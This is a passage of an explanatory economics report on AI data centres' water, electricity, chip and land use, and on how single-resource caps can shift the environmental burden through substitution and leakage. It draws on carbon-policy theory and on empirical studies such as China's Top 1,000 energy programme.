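# Why capping one resource used by AI data centres may move the burden instead of reducing it

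## What AI data centres use, and what it means for a burden to shift

A data centre is a building full of computers, together with the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. AI data centres rely on accelerators, which are chips that perform many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators use accelerators for training, the long computation that produces an AI model, and for inference, running the finished model to answer users.

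Governments have begun to limit what AI data centres may use, typically one resource at a time and only within their own borders. A resource cap is a legal limit on how much of one input, such as water, grid power or chips, an operator may use. A cap's effect on that input is fairly easy to observe, but its effect on the data centre's footprint is harder to see because the footprint includes all the resources the site uses and all the pollution it causes, directly or through its suppliers, in any location.

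### Inputs to a unit of computing

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for about 60 per cent of the electricity used in a modern data centre, and storage and network equipment for up to about 5 per cent each. Cooling takes about 7 per cent at efficient hyperscale sites, the very large data centres run by companies such as Google and Microsoft, and over 30 per cent at less efficient company facilities. AI concentrates the load, and by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

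Making the chips uses water and emits carbon before they are ever switched on. Scott (2026) writes in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, that an average semiconductor factory can use 10 million gallons (38 million litres) of ultrapure water a day. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) conclude in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, a review of 75 studies, that companies systematically under-report both the carbon from manufacturing and the water used to generate their electricity. A limit on what a data centre's own meter records does not cover that carbon or water.

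AI data centres use land for both the campus and the power supply. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) lists an Amazon campus in Indiana on about 1,200 acres of former farmland and a Texas solar project that occupies about 2,300 acres to generate 300 megawatts (MW).

Fibre-optic cable links the site to its users, and the need for a quick reply restricts where some of the work can go. Operators have more freedom over where to put a training run, because no user is waiting for an answer as they would with a chatbot. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that training drew about 35 per cent of AI server power in 2024 and will draw roughly 20 per cent in 2030. If that is right, the work that is easiest to move is a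 shrinking share of the AI load, although some inference can wait too.

### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, which must then be removed from the building. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) divide this process into two stages. First, moving air or a sealed loop of liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger. This stage consumes no water. The second stage releases the heat outside the building, and the designer can choose how to do this.

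A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate. Each litre that evaporates absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of heat, so the machinery has less work to do. Dry cooling removes the heat with air alone, using fans and, in hot weather, chillers that work like large air conditioners. Evaporating water therefore saves electricity compared with dry cooling, by 25 to 35 per cent according to company disclosures that Han and colleagues collected. Many sites use dry cooling for most of the year and evaporate water on the hottest days.

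The phrase "closed-loop cooling" is confusing because it usually describes only the first stage of cooling. For example, Han and colleagues describe a site under construction in Indiana that recirculates the same water in its liquid loop but has also secured 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day for evaporation during peak heat.

### Measuring water and electricity

Water withdrawal is the amount a user takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it has evaporated. Data centres consume about 75 per cent of what they withdraw, against roughly 12 per cent for other users of American public water systems, according to Han and colleagues. Direct water is what the site itself uses. Indirect water is what power plants consume in generating the site's electricity. Some accounts also include the water used to make the chips.

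Engineers track two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water consumed on site per kWh used by the computing equipment. The figures below are for one large American operator, which Han and colleagues do not name. The indirect row uses Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's estimate that gas-fired generation consumes 1.17 litres of water per kWh, assuming that gas plants supply all the power.

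| Measure | Calculation for 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 29.5 billion litres withdrawn − 6.4 billion returned | 23.1 billion litres |
| PUE | 22.26 TWh in total ÷ 20.42 TWh for computing | 1.09 |
| WUE | 23.1 billion litres ÷ 20.42 billion kWh | 1.13 litres per kWh |
| Indirect water | 1.09 kWh × 1.17 litres | 1.28 litres per kWh of computing |
| Direct and indirect | 1.13 + 1.28 | 2.41 litres per kWh of computing |

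A data centre's power source can affect its total water use more than its cooling design does. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put indirect water use at 0.01 litres per kWh for wind and 6.80 for hydropower, whose reservoirs lose water to evaporation. If the same operator ran only on hydropower, its total would be about 8.5 litres per kWh, but its WUE would not change.

Published WUE figures are also not always comparable. Le and Selvaraju, in *Tech Thirst*, an analysis from the research firm Rystad Energy, point out that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Meta count withdrawal where other companies count consumption. Annual averages also hide higher use in hot months such as August. Han and colleagues find that a data centre's use on its highest day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times, and a town's pipes and treatment works have to meet that peak demand.

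### How much they use in total

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the national total. They project a 22 per cent rise in 2025 and a total of 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843 TWh), which would be 11.8 per cent of national use. Worldwide, the IEA puts data centre use at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent in a year, and expects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of global demand. That global share is modest, but the demand causes trouble where it is concentrated. In the United States, data centres alone contributed about half of all growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

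Water totals vary far more, mainly because analysts count different things. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that US data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and twelve times as much, 800 billion litres, indirectly. For the world, Le and Selvaraju estimate 222 billion litres of direct cooling water in 2025, and 644 billion in 2030 if operators take no steps to save it. The engineering firm Arup cites an IEA projection of 1,200 billion litres for 2030. United Nations University researchers, who include the water footprint of the electricity, estimate 9.3 trillion litres for the same year, as Zawya reported. That is fourteen times Le and Selvaraju's figure, and the difference in what they count can explain the gap without any measurement error. A water cap that applies only on site covers direct consumption,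 the smallest of these quantities.

### Kinds of limit, and who sets them

An absolute cap limits a site to a fixed quantity, such as a set number of litres a day, however the site uses it. The Indiana allocation works this way in practice, because the site may be unable to run at full capacity until the utility can deliver the water, which Han and colleagues expect it to do in 2031.

An intensity standard limits use per unit of output or computing, so total use can still grow. Le and Selvaraju describe one example, Singapore's target of less than 2 litres of water per kWh. At just under 2 litres, a site that used 100 million kWh a year for computing could consume almost 200 million litres. If it doubled its computing load, it could consume almost 400 million litres and still comply. PUE has the same weakness. Smith and colleagues report that the average for American data centres improved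 from 1.55 to 1.45 between 2018 and 2024, while their total electricity use at least doubled.

A connection limit restricts the power that a site may draw from the grid, but not necessarily behind-the-meter generation, which comes from power plants at the data centre that supply it directly. A moratorium is a temporary halt to permits, construction or grid connections. Many limits apply only to sites above a certain size. New York's one-year moratorium covers sites of 50 MW or more (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York freezes new data centres for a year*). Groton, Connecticut, bans data centres larger than 12,500 square feet.

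These limits are binding only if they make operators do something they would not otherwise do. AWS's regional WUE ranges from 0.02 litres per kWh in Stockholm to 2.85 in Jakarta, so a ceiling of 2 litres per kWh would require AWS to cut its water use per kWh by about 30% in Jakarta but would change nothing in Stockholm.

Different authorities control the resources that data centres use. In the United States, as Scott explains, local governments decide on land use through zoning and special permits. State utility commissions approve large grid connections, and state agencies regulate water withdrawals and generator exhaust, partly under federal laws such as the Clean Air Act. The federal government has no single statute on data centres, but it can restrict trade in chips, as other national governments can. Control over water is the most fragmented. Han and colleagues count about 50,000 community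 water systems, compared with some 3,000 power utilities. If one water system refuses to supply a data centre, its decision does not bind the others.

Tucson, Arizona, is an example of this division of powers. In August 2025 the city council refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a 290-acre data centre campus, which cut the developer off from city water. But the land was in Pima County, which had already approved the zoning. According to Scott, the developer replaced the water-cooled design with a closed-loop air-conditioning system and by December had an agreement for 286 MW of electricity.

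### How a burden moves

Operators facing a binding cap can respond in three ways. They can use less of the capped resource, by building less or by getting more computing from each unit of it. They can use more of an unregulated resource in its place, as in Tucson, which is called input substitution. Or they can relocate, usually by constructing the next building elsewhere rather than moving existing machines.

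Leakage is a rise in resource use or pollution that a rule causes outside its scope. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the fall within the rule's scope. Suppose a county's water cap leads data centres there to consume 100 million litres a year less. Some switch to dry cooling and need an extra 20 million kWh, and gas plants outside the county consume about 23 million litres to generate it. One company responds by building its next hall across the county line, where it consumes 37 million litres. Leakage is 60 million litres and the leakage rate is 60 per cent, so the cap saves 40 million litres overall. At a leakage rate of 100 per cent it would save nothing, and above that total water use would rise.

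That calculation has two difficulties. Saying that the rule "causes" an increase requires a judgement about what would have happened without it. If the company had always planned to build across the county line, those 37 million litres are growth, not leakage. The rate also measures only one resource at a time. With Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid's emission factors for gas, the extra electricity would add some 8,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which a leakage rate in litres does not count.

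### Local and global harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, so a rule that merely shifts emissions from one state to another does not reduce warming, and can increase it. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid put emissions at about 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour for gas power and 950 for coal. If a data centre moves from a place where gas plants meet the extra demand to one where coal plants do, the carbon leakage rate is well over 200 per cent.

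The harm from using water depends on where it is drawn. Scott reports that a Meta data centre accounts for 10 per cent of water use in Newton County, Georgia, where projections show demand exceeding supply by 2030. Taking the same amount from a basin with water to spare might harm nobody, so a rule that moved all of the use there could still be an improvement, and policymakers may intend that. Le and Selvaraju expect regions under high or extremely high water stress to account for 34 per cent of the sector's direct water consumption by 2030. The harm from air pollution from generators and power plants also depends on place, since it rises with the number of people downwind and how much pollution they already breathe. Moving the burden can therefore reduce the total harm, or merely shift it to a poorer community.

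Reducing one of these two kinds of harm can increase the other. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) stress that low-carbon electricity does not automatically have a small water or land footprint in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, the United Nations University study that produced the 9.3 trillion litre figure. Their example, as reported by the Mail & Guardian, is Brazil's largely hydroelectric grid, which has a carbon footprint 77 per cent below the world average but water and land footprints nearly three times the average. Whether moving a data centre there is an improvement depends on which harm the rule was meant to reduce and on the condition of the river affected.

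### The question and the evidence

When a government caps one resource in one place, how much of the saving remains after operators adjust, and what kind of rule preserves most of it? Economic theory can identify the conditions that favour leakage, but estimating its size requires measurements. Earlier carbon and water rules provide measurements from power plants, factories and farms, which may be harder to move than a planned data centre. Engineering estimates show what an operator would give up by switching from water to electricity, but not whether it will switch. Cases of data centres under actual limits are the most direct evidence, but they are few and recent, and developers rarely reveal what they would have built otherwise. Siting models simulate that missing comparison and are only as reliable as their assumptions about cost and demand. Poor disclosure weakens all of this work because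 most operators publish annual water totals, often as a single figure for the whole company, which can fall while use at one site rises.

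## What economic theory predicts when only one resource or one place is capped

Economists usually assume that an operator produces computing as cheaply as it can. When one input is capped, the operator uses more of other inputs in its place, as happened in Tucson. This is the substitution effect. The cap also raises the operator's costs, so the operator charges more, sells less computing and needs less of every input. This is the output effect. Both effects reduce use of the capped resource, but for a resource that can replace it, the substitution effect increases use while the output effect reduces it. A water cap therefore lowers a data centre's electricity use only if the output effect is larger.

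### A worked example with water and electricity

Suppose that cooling one unit of computing takes W units of water and E units of electricity, and that any combination works as long as W × E = 100. Water and electricity each cost $1 a unit. The cheapest combination is 10 units of each, which costs $20. If a new rule limits water to 5 units per unit of computing, the operator has to use 20 units of electricity, and cooling costs $25.

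Cooling now costs 25 per cent more, but it is a small part of the bill. If it was 5 per cent of total cost, a unit of computing that cost $400 now costs $405, an increase of 1.25 per cent. The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is −1 and the operator passes on the whole increase, output falls by about 1.2 per cent. Total cooling electricity rises from 10 units to 19.75, and water use falls from 10 units to 4.94. Of the 5.06 units of water saved, 5 come from substitution.

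Output falls only slightly because cooling is a small share of total cost. The fall is roughly the cooling share times the rise in cooling cost times the size of the demand elasticity, or 0.05 × 25 per cent × 1 = 1.25 per cent. The small share does not shrink the substitution effect in the same way, because the operator has to make up for the missing water however small the cooling bill is. Output would have to halve to keep cooling electricity at 10, and with a price rise of 1.25 per cent that would take a demand elasticity of about −56.

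A share of 5 per cent is realistic. The investment bank Bernstein puts cooling equipment at about 4 per cent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The research group Epoch AI models a large American site that costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. The group's assumptions about power prices and use imply that electricity makes up about 7 per cent of that cost, and electricity for cooling and other overheads under 1 per cent.

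The demand elasticity is less certain. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill their business customers. Using daily price differences between companies that offer the same model, they estimate short-run elasticities just above one in size, though they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. Customers can switch between those companies easily, so demand in the whole market is probably less responsive to price. It may become more responsive over longer periods. According to an analysis by the consultancy Bain, reported in Fortune (2026), token costs halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. If price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about −2.5, but the models also improved that year.

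The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the limit at 5 units of water.

| Assumption changed | Cost of computing | Computing sold | Cooling electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.25% | −1.2% | +98% |
| Cooling is 1% of total cost | +0.25% | −0.25% | +99.5% |
| Cooling is 20% of total cost | +5% | −4.8% | +90% |
| Demand elasticity is −2.5 | +1.25% | −3.1% | +94% |
| Elasticity of substitution is 2 | +0.4% | −0.4% | +66% |
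| Elasticity of substitution is 0.75 | +2.4% | −2.4% | +141% |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Under the rule W × E = 100, it equals 1. As the last row of the table shows, a water cap increases electricity use by more when the elasticity is lower, because each unit of water takes more electricity to replace. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of electricity would be enough to meet a water limit of 5.

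At an elasticity of zero, electricity cannot replace water. Every unit of computing needs 10 units of water and 10 of electricity, so a site can save water only by computing less. Halving its water halves both its computing and its cooling electricity, so a water cap would in effect cap computing at that site.

The IEA puts cooling at about 7 per cent of electricity use at an efficient hyperscale site, so doubling the electricity used for cooling would raise the site's total by only about 6 per cent, after accounting for the small fall in output.

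The limit in the example is an intensity standard, so if demand doubled, the site's water use would climb back to 9.9 units and cooling electricity would reach 39.5. An absolute cap of 5 units for the whole site would hold water use at 5, but operators would substitute more electricity for water. If they compete on price, cooling electricity would rise to about 63 units, compared with 20 with no rule. An absolute cap therefore protects water better, but in a growing industry it also increases use of the substitute more.

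### One site among many

An elasticity of −1 may be reasonable for computing as a whole, but it is too small in magnitude for one county. Customers can buy computing from elsewhere, and the operator may own sites in several states. A rise in local costs can therefore cut local output by far more than 1.2 per cent while world output hardly changes. If the operator can easily replace the capped resource with another, the computing stays where it is and the burden moves to the other resource, but if replacement is difficult, the computing is more likely to move.

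Holland (2012), in *Spillovers from Climate Policy to Other Pollutants*, found a large output effect. He studied 178 generating units at Californian power plants from 1997 to 2004, of which 29 were in areas that moved into or out of stricter federal smog rules. Under the rules, which targeted nitrogen oxides, emissions of those gases fell by about 40 per cent, roughly half through substitution and half because the plants generated less. Carbon dioxide, which the rules did not cover, fell by about 30 per cent, almost entirely because of lower output. Other plants presumably made up much of the lost output, but Holland's estimates do not cover them, so they do not show whether total emissions fell.

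### Rules that reach only some producers

Economists call a rule that covers only part of an industry incomplete regulation. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, models it in an industry with a few large producers, each aware that producing more will lower the market price. Some must buy a permit for every tonne they emit and the rest are exempt. The permits raise the regulated firms' costs, so they produce less. The market price rises, and the exempt firms expand. In Fowlie's 2007 working version, the resulting increase in emissions is:

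Leakage = (N₁ × N₀ × τ × e₁ × e₀) ÷ ((N + 1) × b)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of regulated and exempt firms, N is the total, τ is the permit price, e₁ and e₀ are the two groups' average emissions per unit of output, and b is the steepness of the demand curve. If all firms are equally clean, dividing this by the cut at the regulated firms gives a leakage rate of N₀ ÷ (N₀ + 1), so half of the saving is lost with one exempt firm and 90 per cent with nine. Leakage generally rises with competition, and also with contracts to sell output in advance, because they make firms compete harder.

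The exempt firms' emissions per unit of output matter as much as their number. If a regulated firm's only rival is exempt and emits more than twice as much per unit, total emissions rise. In Fowlie's simulation of California's electricity market, based on plant data, emissions fell, but a carbon limit that exempted out-of-state generators achieved about a third of the reduction that a complete one would have, at more than twice the cost per ton. The working version of the paper estimated a leakage rate of 62 to 65 per cent.

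The theoretical model fits data centres imperfectly in two ways. It assumes that exempt firms can expand at constant cost without running out of capacity, which exaggerates leakage if power or chips are in short supply. It also assumes that regulated and exempt plants belong to rival firms, but a cloud company with sites on both sides of a county line can move work between them without losing a customer, so leakage may occur without any change in the market price.

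Incomplete regulation can sometimes work better than complete regulation. This follows from the theory of the second best, which dates from the 1950s and holds that a government that cannot correct one fault in a market may make matters worse by correcting another. In Fowlie's model, the existing fault is market power, which causes the cheapest producers to hold back output. If those producers are exempt, incomplete regulation shifts production towards them and can leave society better off than complete regulation would. If they are also cleaner, total emissions can be lower too.

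For a water cap, the uncorrected problem is likely to be that the price of electricity leaves out the harm from generating it. In the worked example, the cap saves 5.06 units of water and adds 9.75 units of electricity. This reduces total harm only if a unit of electricity does less than about 52 per cent as much harm as a unit of water. Even if only water matters, the cap increases total water consumption if power plants consume more than 0.52 units of water per unit of electricity, although the site's own use falls by half.

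### Negative leakage

A rule can also reduce pollution outside its reach. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes how this might happen, using a model of two sectors that each use carbon and a clean input such as capital. Only one sector pays a carbon tax. Its product becomes more expensive, so consumers buy more from the untaxed sector, which pushes that sector's emissions up. But the taxed sector also needs more capital to replace carbon, and the total supply of capital is fixed. It therefore draws capital away from the untaxed sector, which shrinks that sector and pushes its emissions down.

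A carbon tax on one sector can raise or lower emissions in the untaxed sector, depending on how easily consumers and the taxed sector adjust. In the 2011 working version by Fullerton and colleagues, the change in the untaxed sector's emissions is proportional to σU − σY, where σU measures how readily consumers switch between the two products and σY measures how readily the taxed sector replaces carbon with capital. In their illustration, the tax rises by 10 per cent and σU is 0.5. Emissions in the untaxed sector then rise by about 1 per cent if the taxed sector cannot replace carbon at all (σY = 0), and fall by about 4 per cent if σY is 2.

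Data centres may compete for scarce inputs in a similar way. If a water cap makes operators in one region buy more chillers and transformers, and factories cannot produce more of them, fewer are left for new sites elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the replacement input in the model is clean, while a data centre replaces water with electricity. Any water saved elsewhere therefore comes with more power use at the capped site.

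Larger models suggest that negative leakage is rare. Carbone, in *Linking Numerical and Analytical Models of Carbon Leakage*, simulated a 20 per cent cut in emissions from the electricity sector. His central estimate was a positive leakage rate of 9.5 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when he assumed that fuel producers would supply any amount at the same price, and rose to 17 per cent with the least flexible supply. When a regulated sector burns less fuel and producers do not cut output to match, the price drops and other users buy more. Carbone found some negative rates, down to −8.5 per cent, but only with fully flexible fuel supply. Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*, agree that leakage would be negative only if fuel supply were almost infinitely flexible, and measured supply elasticities for fossil fuels are below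 1.

Even when negative leakage occurs, it may not leave the economy better off overall. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney show in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* that negative leakage always comes with an economic loss in their model, before counting the benefit of lower emissions. The other sector pollutes less because it produces less.

### The waterbed effect

Local rules often operate inside a larger carbon market, such as the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) or the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in the north-eastern United States. If the market has a fixed cap on total emissions, a power plant that emits a tonne less frees a permit that another emitter buys, so total emissions do not change. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

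Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2025), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, separate it from leakage, which can happen even when the carbon price stays the same. In an earlier version, Perino and colleagues express the result of a local policy as:

Change in total emissions = (1 − L) × (1 − W) × local change

L is the leakage rate and W is the size of the waterbed effect. W is 100 per cent under a fixed cap and 0 under a simple carbon tax. Many real markets fall in between, including the EU ETS, which has had a mechanism for cancelling unused permits since its 2018 reform. If a local rule cuts emissions by 100 tonnes, L is 28 per cent and W is 50 per cent, total emissions fall by 36 tonnes.

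Under a fixed carbon cap, the waterbed effect applies to both cuts and increases in data centres' electricity use. Limiting grid power in a region with such a cap does not reduce total emissions from the plants it covers, although it may still relieve the local grid. Similarly, a water cap that pushes operators towards dry cooling increases electricity demand, but this raises the permit price rather than those emissions, because the extra generation has to compete for the same permits. The carbon cap does not limit indirect water use or emissions from plants outside the market.

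Perino and colleagues also derive a formula for L when a government orders producers in one place to cut output:

L = relative dirtiness × s ÷ (s + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

Relative dirtiness is emissions per unit of output elsewhere divided by emissions per unit at home. The market share of producers elsewhere is s. The demand elasticity is written as a positive number, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers elsewhere expand output when the price rises by 1 per cent. In their example, both places are equally clean, s is 20 per cent and the demand elasticity is 0.5. The leakage rate is then 67 per cent if the supply elasticity is 5, 28 per cent if it is 1, and zero if producers elsewhere cannot expand.

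The formula applies to rules that restrict supply. In the model, measures that reduce demand, such as energy-efficiency programmes, have the opposite effect because they take sales from producers everywhere. With the same market share as before, and equally responsive producers in both places, the leakage rate is −25 per cent, so each tonne saved locally comes with another quarter of a tonne saved elsewhere.

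### Does the scarcest input decide?

The formula suggests that we can predict leakage for data centres by identifying the scarcest input, since world computing cannot grow faster than that input allows. If chips are scarce and power is plentiful, a region that limits power will just lose its chips to other regions. If power is scarce everywhere, other regions cannot power the displaced chips, so a local limit reduces the total.

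For a single county, nearly all competing supply is elsewhere. The rates below assume that s is 95 per cent, the demand elasticity is 1 and each unit of computing uses the same amount of the resource everywhere.

| Supply elasticity of computing elsewhere | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

The argument so far holds, at least for power, but chips are different. If the number of chips is fixed and owners run them all, the leakage rate for computing is 100 per cent, because any chips the county gives up are used elsewhere. As with fuel in Carbone's simulations, a scarce input released by one user goes to another. The formula would seem to imply no leakage, since other regions cannot expand on their own when chips are the bottleneck, which would make their supply elasticity zero. But it assumes that a cut in one place leaves production costs in the other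 unchanged, and the chips released by the county change those costs.

The effect of a local cap therefore depends on whether the scarce input can move. Owners can ship chips to another continent, but not a river or spare capacity on a local grid. Power falls in between, because some of the equipment that provides it is mobile. If other regions are short of power because gas turbines or transformers are scarce, a limit in one county may free that equipment for use elsewhere, as it would free chips. A power limit has its full effect on the total only where the obstacles elsewhere are fixed in place, such as transmission lines already at capacity.

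The chips' owners have a strong reason to move them. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of a large AI data centre, and electricity for about 7 per cent on the assumptions above. Leaving a server idle therefore wastes more than eight times the cost of the power it would have used, and most owners would rather pay twice as much for electricity than switch the server off.

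Scarce power also changes the worked example, in which the operator could buy as much electricity as it wanted at $1 a unit. Suppose a site has a fixed 100 MW connection and no generators of its own, and uses 7 MW for cooling and the rest for computing. If a water cap doubles the electricity needed to cool each unit of computing, the site has to fit both uses within the same 100 MW, so its computing falls by about 6.5 per cent. Its water use falls and its electricity use stays the same. The lost computing may move elsewhere, but only if another site has both power and chips to spare.

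It is hard to tell which input is currently scarcest. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon in 2026 saying that they could not meet demand, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A shortage of chips could explain these statements, but so could a shortage of powered buildings to put them in. The bottleneck can also differ between regions and is unlikely to last. As chip factories expand, a fall in one region's demand should partly reduce production, so leakage through chips should drop below 100 per cent. As other regions build power plants and lines, leakage from a power limit should rise.

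### When a single-resource cap reduces the total

A cap has the best chance of reducing the whole footprint when the operator has no good substitute, or when the substitute has a binding limit of its own. Holland shows that if a second pollutant is already under a fixed cap, limiting the first changes the price of permits for the second but not its quantity. Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Multiple Pollutants, Uncovered Sectors, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, similarly find that the spillover does not reduce welfare if a binding permit system covers the other pollutant. A tax on the second pollutant is less reliable because the quantity of that pollutant can still rise. *Multiple pollutants, co-benefits, and suboptimal environmental policies* (2018) adds that, under a tax, whether the spillover helps or harms depends partly on whether the tax is above or below the damage the pollutant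 causes. A water cap is therefore safer where a firm limit on power, or on power-plant pollution, already exists.

Closing off substitution makes relocation more attractive, which can undo the saving. The saving will hold if other places cannot expand, which requires a bottleneck that stays where it is. A rule that covers more of the market also helps, though sometimes only modestly. In the formula of Perino and colleagues, with a demand elasticity of 1, extending a rule from 5 to 50 per cent of the market lowers the leakage rate from 49 to 33 per cent if the supply elasticity elsewhere is 1, but only from 83 to 71 per cent if it is 5.

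A cap on one resource or place can reduce the overall burden only if it is tight enough to constrain use and limits the total quantity rather than use per unit of computing. A larger cap must also not already fix that total. For example, a local cut in carbon emissions under a fixed regional cap does not reduce the region's total emissions, though it may still affect the local grid or air.

A local cap can still reduce total water use when computing moves elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the displaced computing reappears in a place that uses half as much water per unit of computing, including water used by power plants, the leakage rate for water is 40 per cent and 60 per cent of the saving remains. If the new location uses more than 1.25 times as much water per unit, the cap increases total water use.

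## Statistical studies of carbon, energy and air-pollution rules

In theory, a leakage rate can be anything from below zero to above 100 per cent, depending on how easily production moves and which producers have room to expand. Economists have tried to measure it by studying rules that limited energy use or pollution at some factories and power plants but not at others. Their estimates range from no detectable leakage among French manufacturers to complete leakage among American companies under smog rules.

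### Difference-in-differences

Nobody can observe what a regulated factory would have done without the rule, so most of these studies compare regulated factories with similar unregulated ones. Suppose a group of regulated factories used 100 units of energy before a rule and 110 after it, while an unregulated group went from 100 to 125. Without the rule, the regulated group would presumably have reached 125 too, so the estimated effect is a cut of 15 units. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's. It relies on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule, which researchers check by comparing the groups' trends in the years before it.

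The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison group. Leakage violates that assumption, so a study that does not look for it will overstate the rule's effect. Suppose 5 of the unregulated group's 25 extra units came from customers who had left the regulated factories. Without the rule, both groups would have reached 120. The regulated group's true cut is then 10 units, and the two groups together saved only 5. An analyst who took the estimate of 15 as the total saving would report three times the true figure.

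### China's Top 1,000 programme

China's Top 1,000 Energy Conservation Program is the closest to a resource cap among the rules that economists have studied in this way. The program, announced in 2006, covered 1,008 firms in nine energy-intensive industries, including steel, chemicals and electric power. These firms accounted for 47 per cent of China's industrial energy use in 2004. The stated aim was to make them more efficient, but officials found efficiency hard to monitor and in practice gave each firm a quota for its total energy use. Enforcement was strict because local officials' careers depended partly on meeting the targets.

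*Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compares the Top 1,000 firms with large energy users that the government regulated only after 2011. Relative to that group, the Top 1,000 firms cut their energy use by about 16 per cent (13 to 16 per cent, depending on the statistical controls) and their output by about 20 per cent (10 to 23 per cent). They met their quotas by producing less, and their energy efficiency did not measurably improve. The results rule out an efficiency gain of more than 4 per cent, against a government goal of 20 per cent.

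Other companies in the same business groups replaced much of the lost production. Chen and colleagues used ownership records to identify affiliates, which are companies linked to a regulated firm through shareholdings. Output at affiliates in the same narrow industry rose by about 12 per cent. Each regulated firm had 2.45 such affiliates on average, and a typical affiliate was 19.3 per cent of its size. With an estimated rise of 12.7 per cent, the affiliates' extra output was 2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7%, or about 6 per cent of the regulated firm's output. The matching estimate of the regulated firm's loss is 14.5 per cent, so the affiliates replaced about 41 per cent of the loss. Affiliates in other lines of business did not grow, which suggests that the quotas caused the increase, rather than a general boom in large business groups.

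Output also rose at unregulated competitors with no ownership link to regulated firms, by 7 to 8 per cent on average and by more in industries with stricter quotas. The comparison group was therefore growing partly because of the programme. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues built a model of the industry, in which regulated firms' output fell by 14 per cent and comparison firms' output rose by 6.5 per cent. A simple comparison of the two groups shows a gap of 20 per cent, which overstates the fall at regulated firms. It also understates the growth of affiliates, whose output rose by 19 per cent in the model but by only about 13 per cent relative to the comparison firms.

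The model's figures can also be used to calculate a leakage rate for energy. The table uses the model's assumption that each regulated firm cut its energy use by the full 20 per cent. The last column is in millions of tonnes of coal equivalent a year, based on the 670 million that the regulated firms used in 2004.

| Firms | Share of energy use before the programme | Change | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
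| Regulated firms | 56% | −20% | −134 |
| Their affiliates | 30% | +21% | +74 |
| Unrelated firms | 14% | +6.5% | +11 |
| All firms in these industries | 100% | −4% | −49 |

Leakage is 85 million tonnes, a rate of about 64 per cent. This is higher than the 41 per cent for output because it includes unrelated firms and corrects the bias in the estimate for affiliates. The programme still reduced total energy use by 4 per cent, or 48 million tonnes by Chen and colleagues' rounding. Looking only at the regulated firms and taking the 16 per cent estimate at face value would have put the reduction at about 100 million tonnes.

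The model is weakest at predicting the affiliates' energy use. In the data, that use rose by 30 to 32 per cent, well above the model's prediction, but the data cover only the larger affiliates. If smaller ones responded in the same way, the true saving was below 4 per cent. The model also holds energy efficiency fixed, which may be too pessimistic over a longer period. One regulated firm began installing new machinery in 2007 and saw no efficiency gains until 2011.

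Chen and colleagues then simulated a rule that limits the energy use of a whole business group and lets the group decide where to produce. For the same rise in consumer prices, total energy use falls by 4.36 per cent, compared with 3.97 per cent under the actual programme. The actual programme gave groups a reason to shift production from their most productive firm to less productive affiliates. The group-level rule removes that reason, so each unit of energy saved costs less. Although the rule does not cover unrelated competitors, it performs almost as well as a tax on all energy use. The tax is worth its cost if avoiding a ton of carbon is worth at least $153, compared with $154 for the group-level rule and $161 for the actual programme.

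### The US Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act regulates by place. If a single monitor in a county records too much of a pollutant, the federal government can declare that the county fails the standard, and the state must then tighten controls on plants there. A company may respond by releasing waste into water or land instead of air, or by producing more in other counties.

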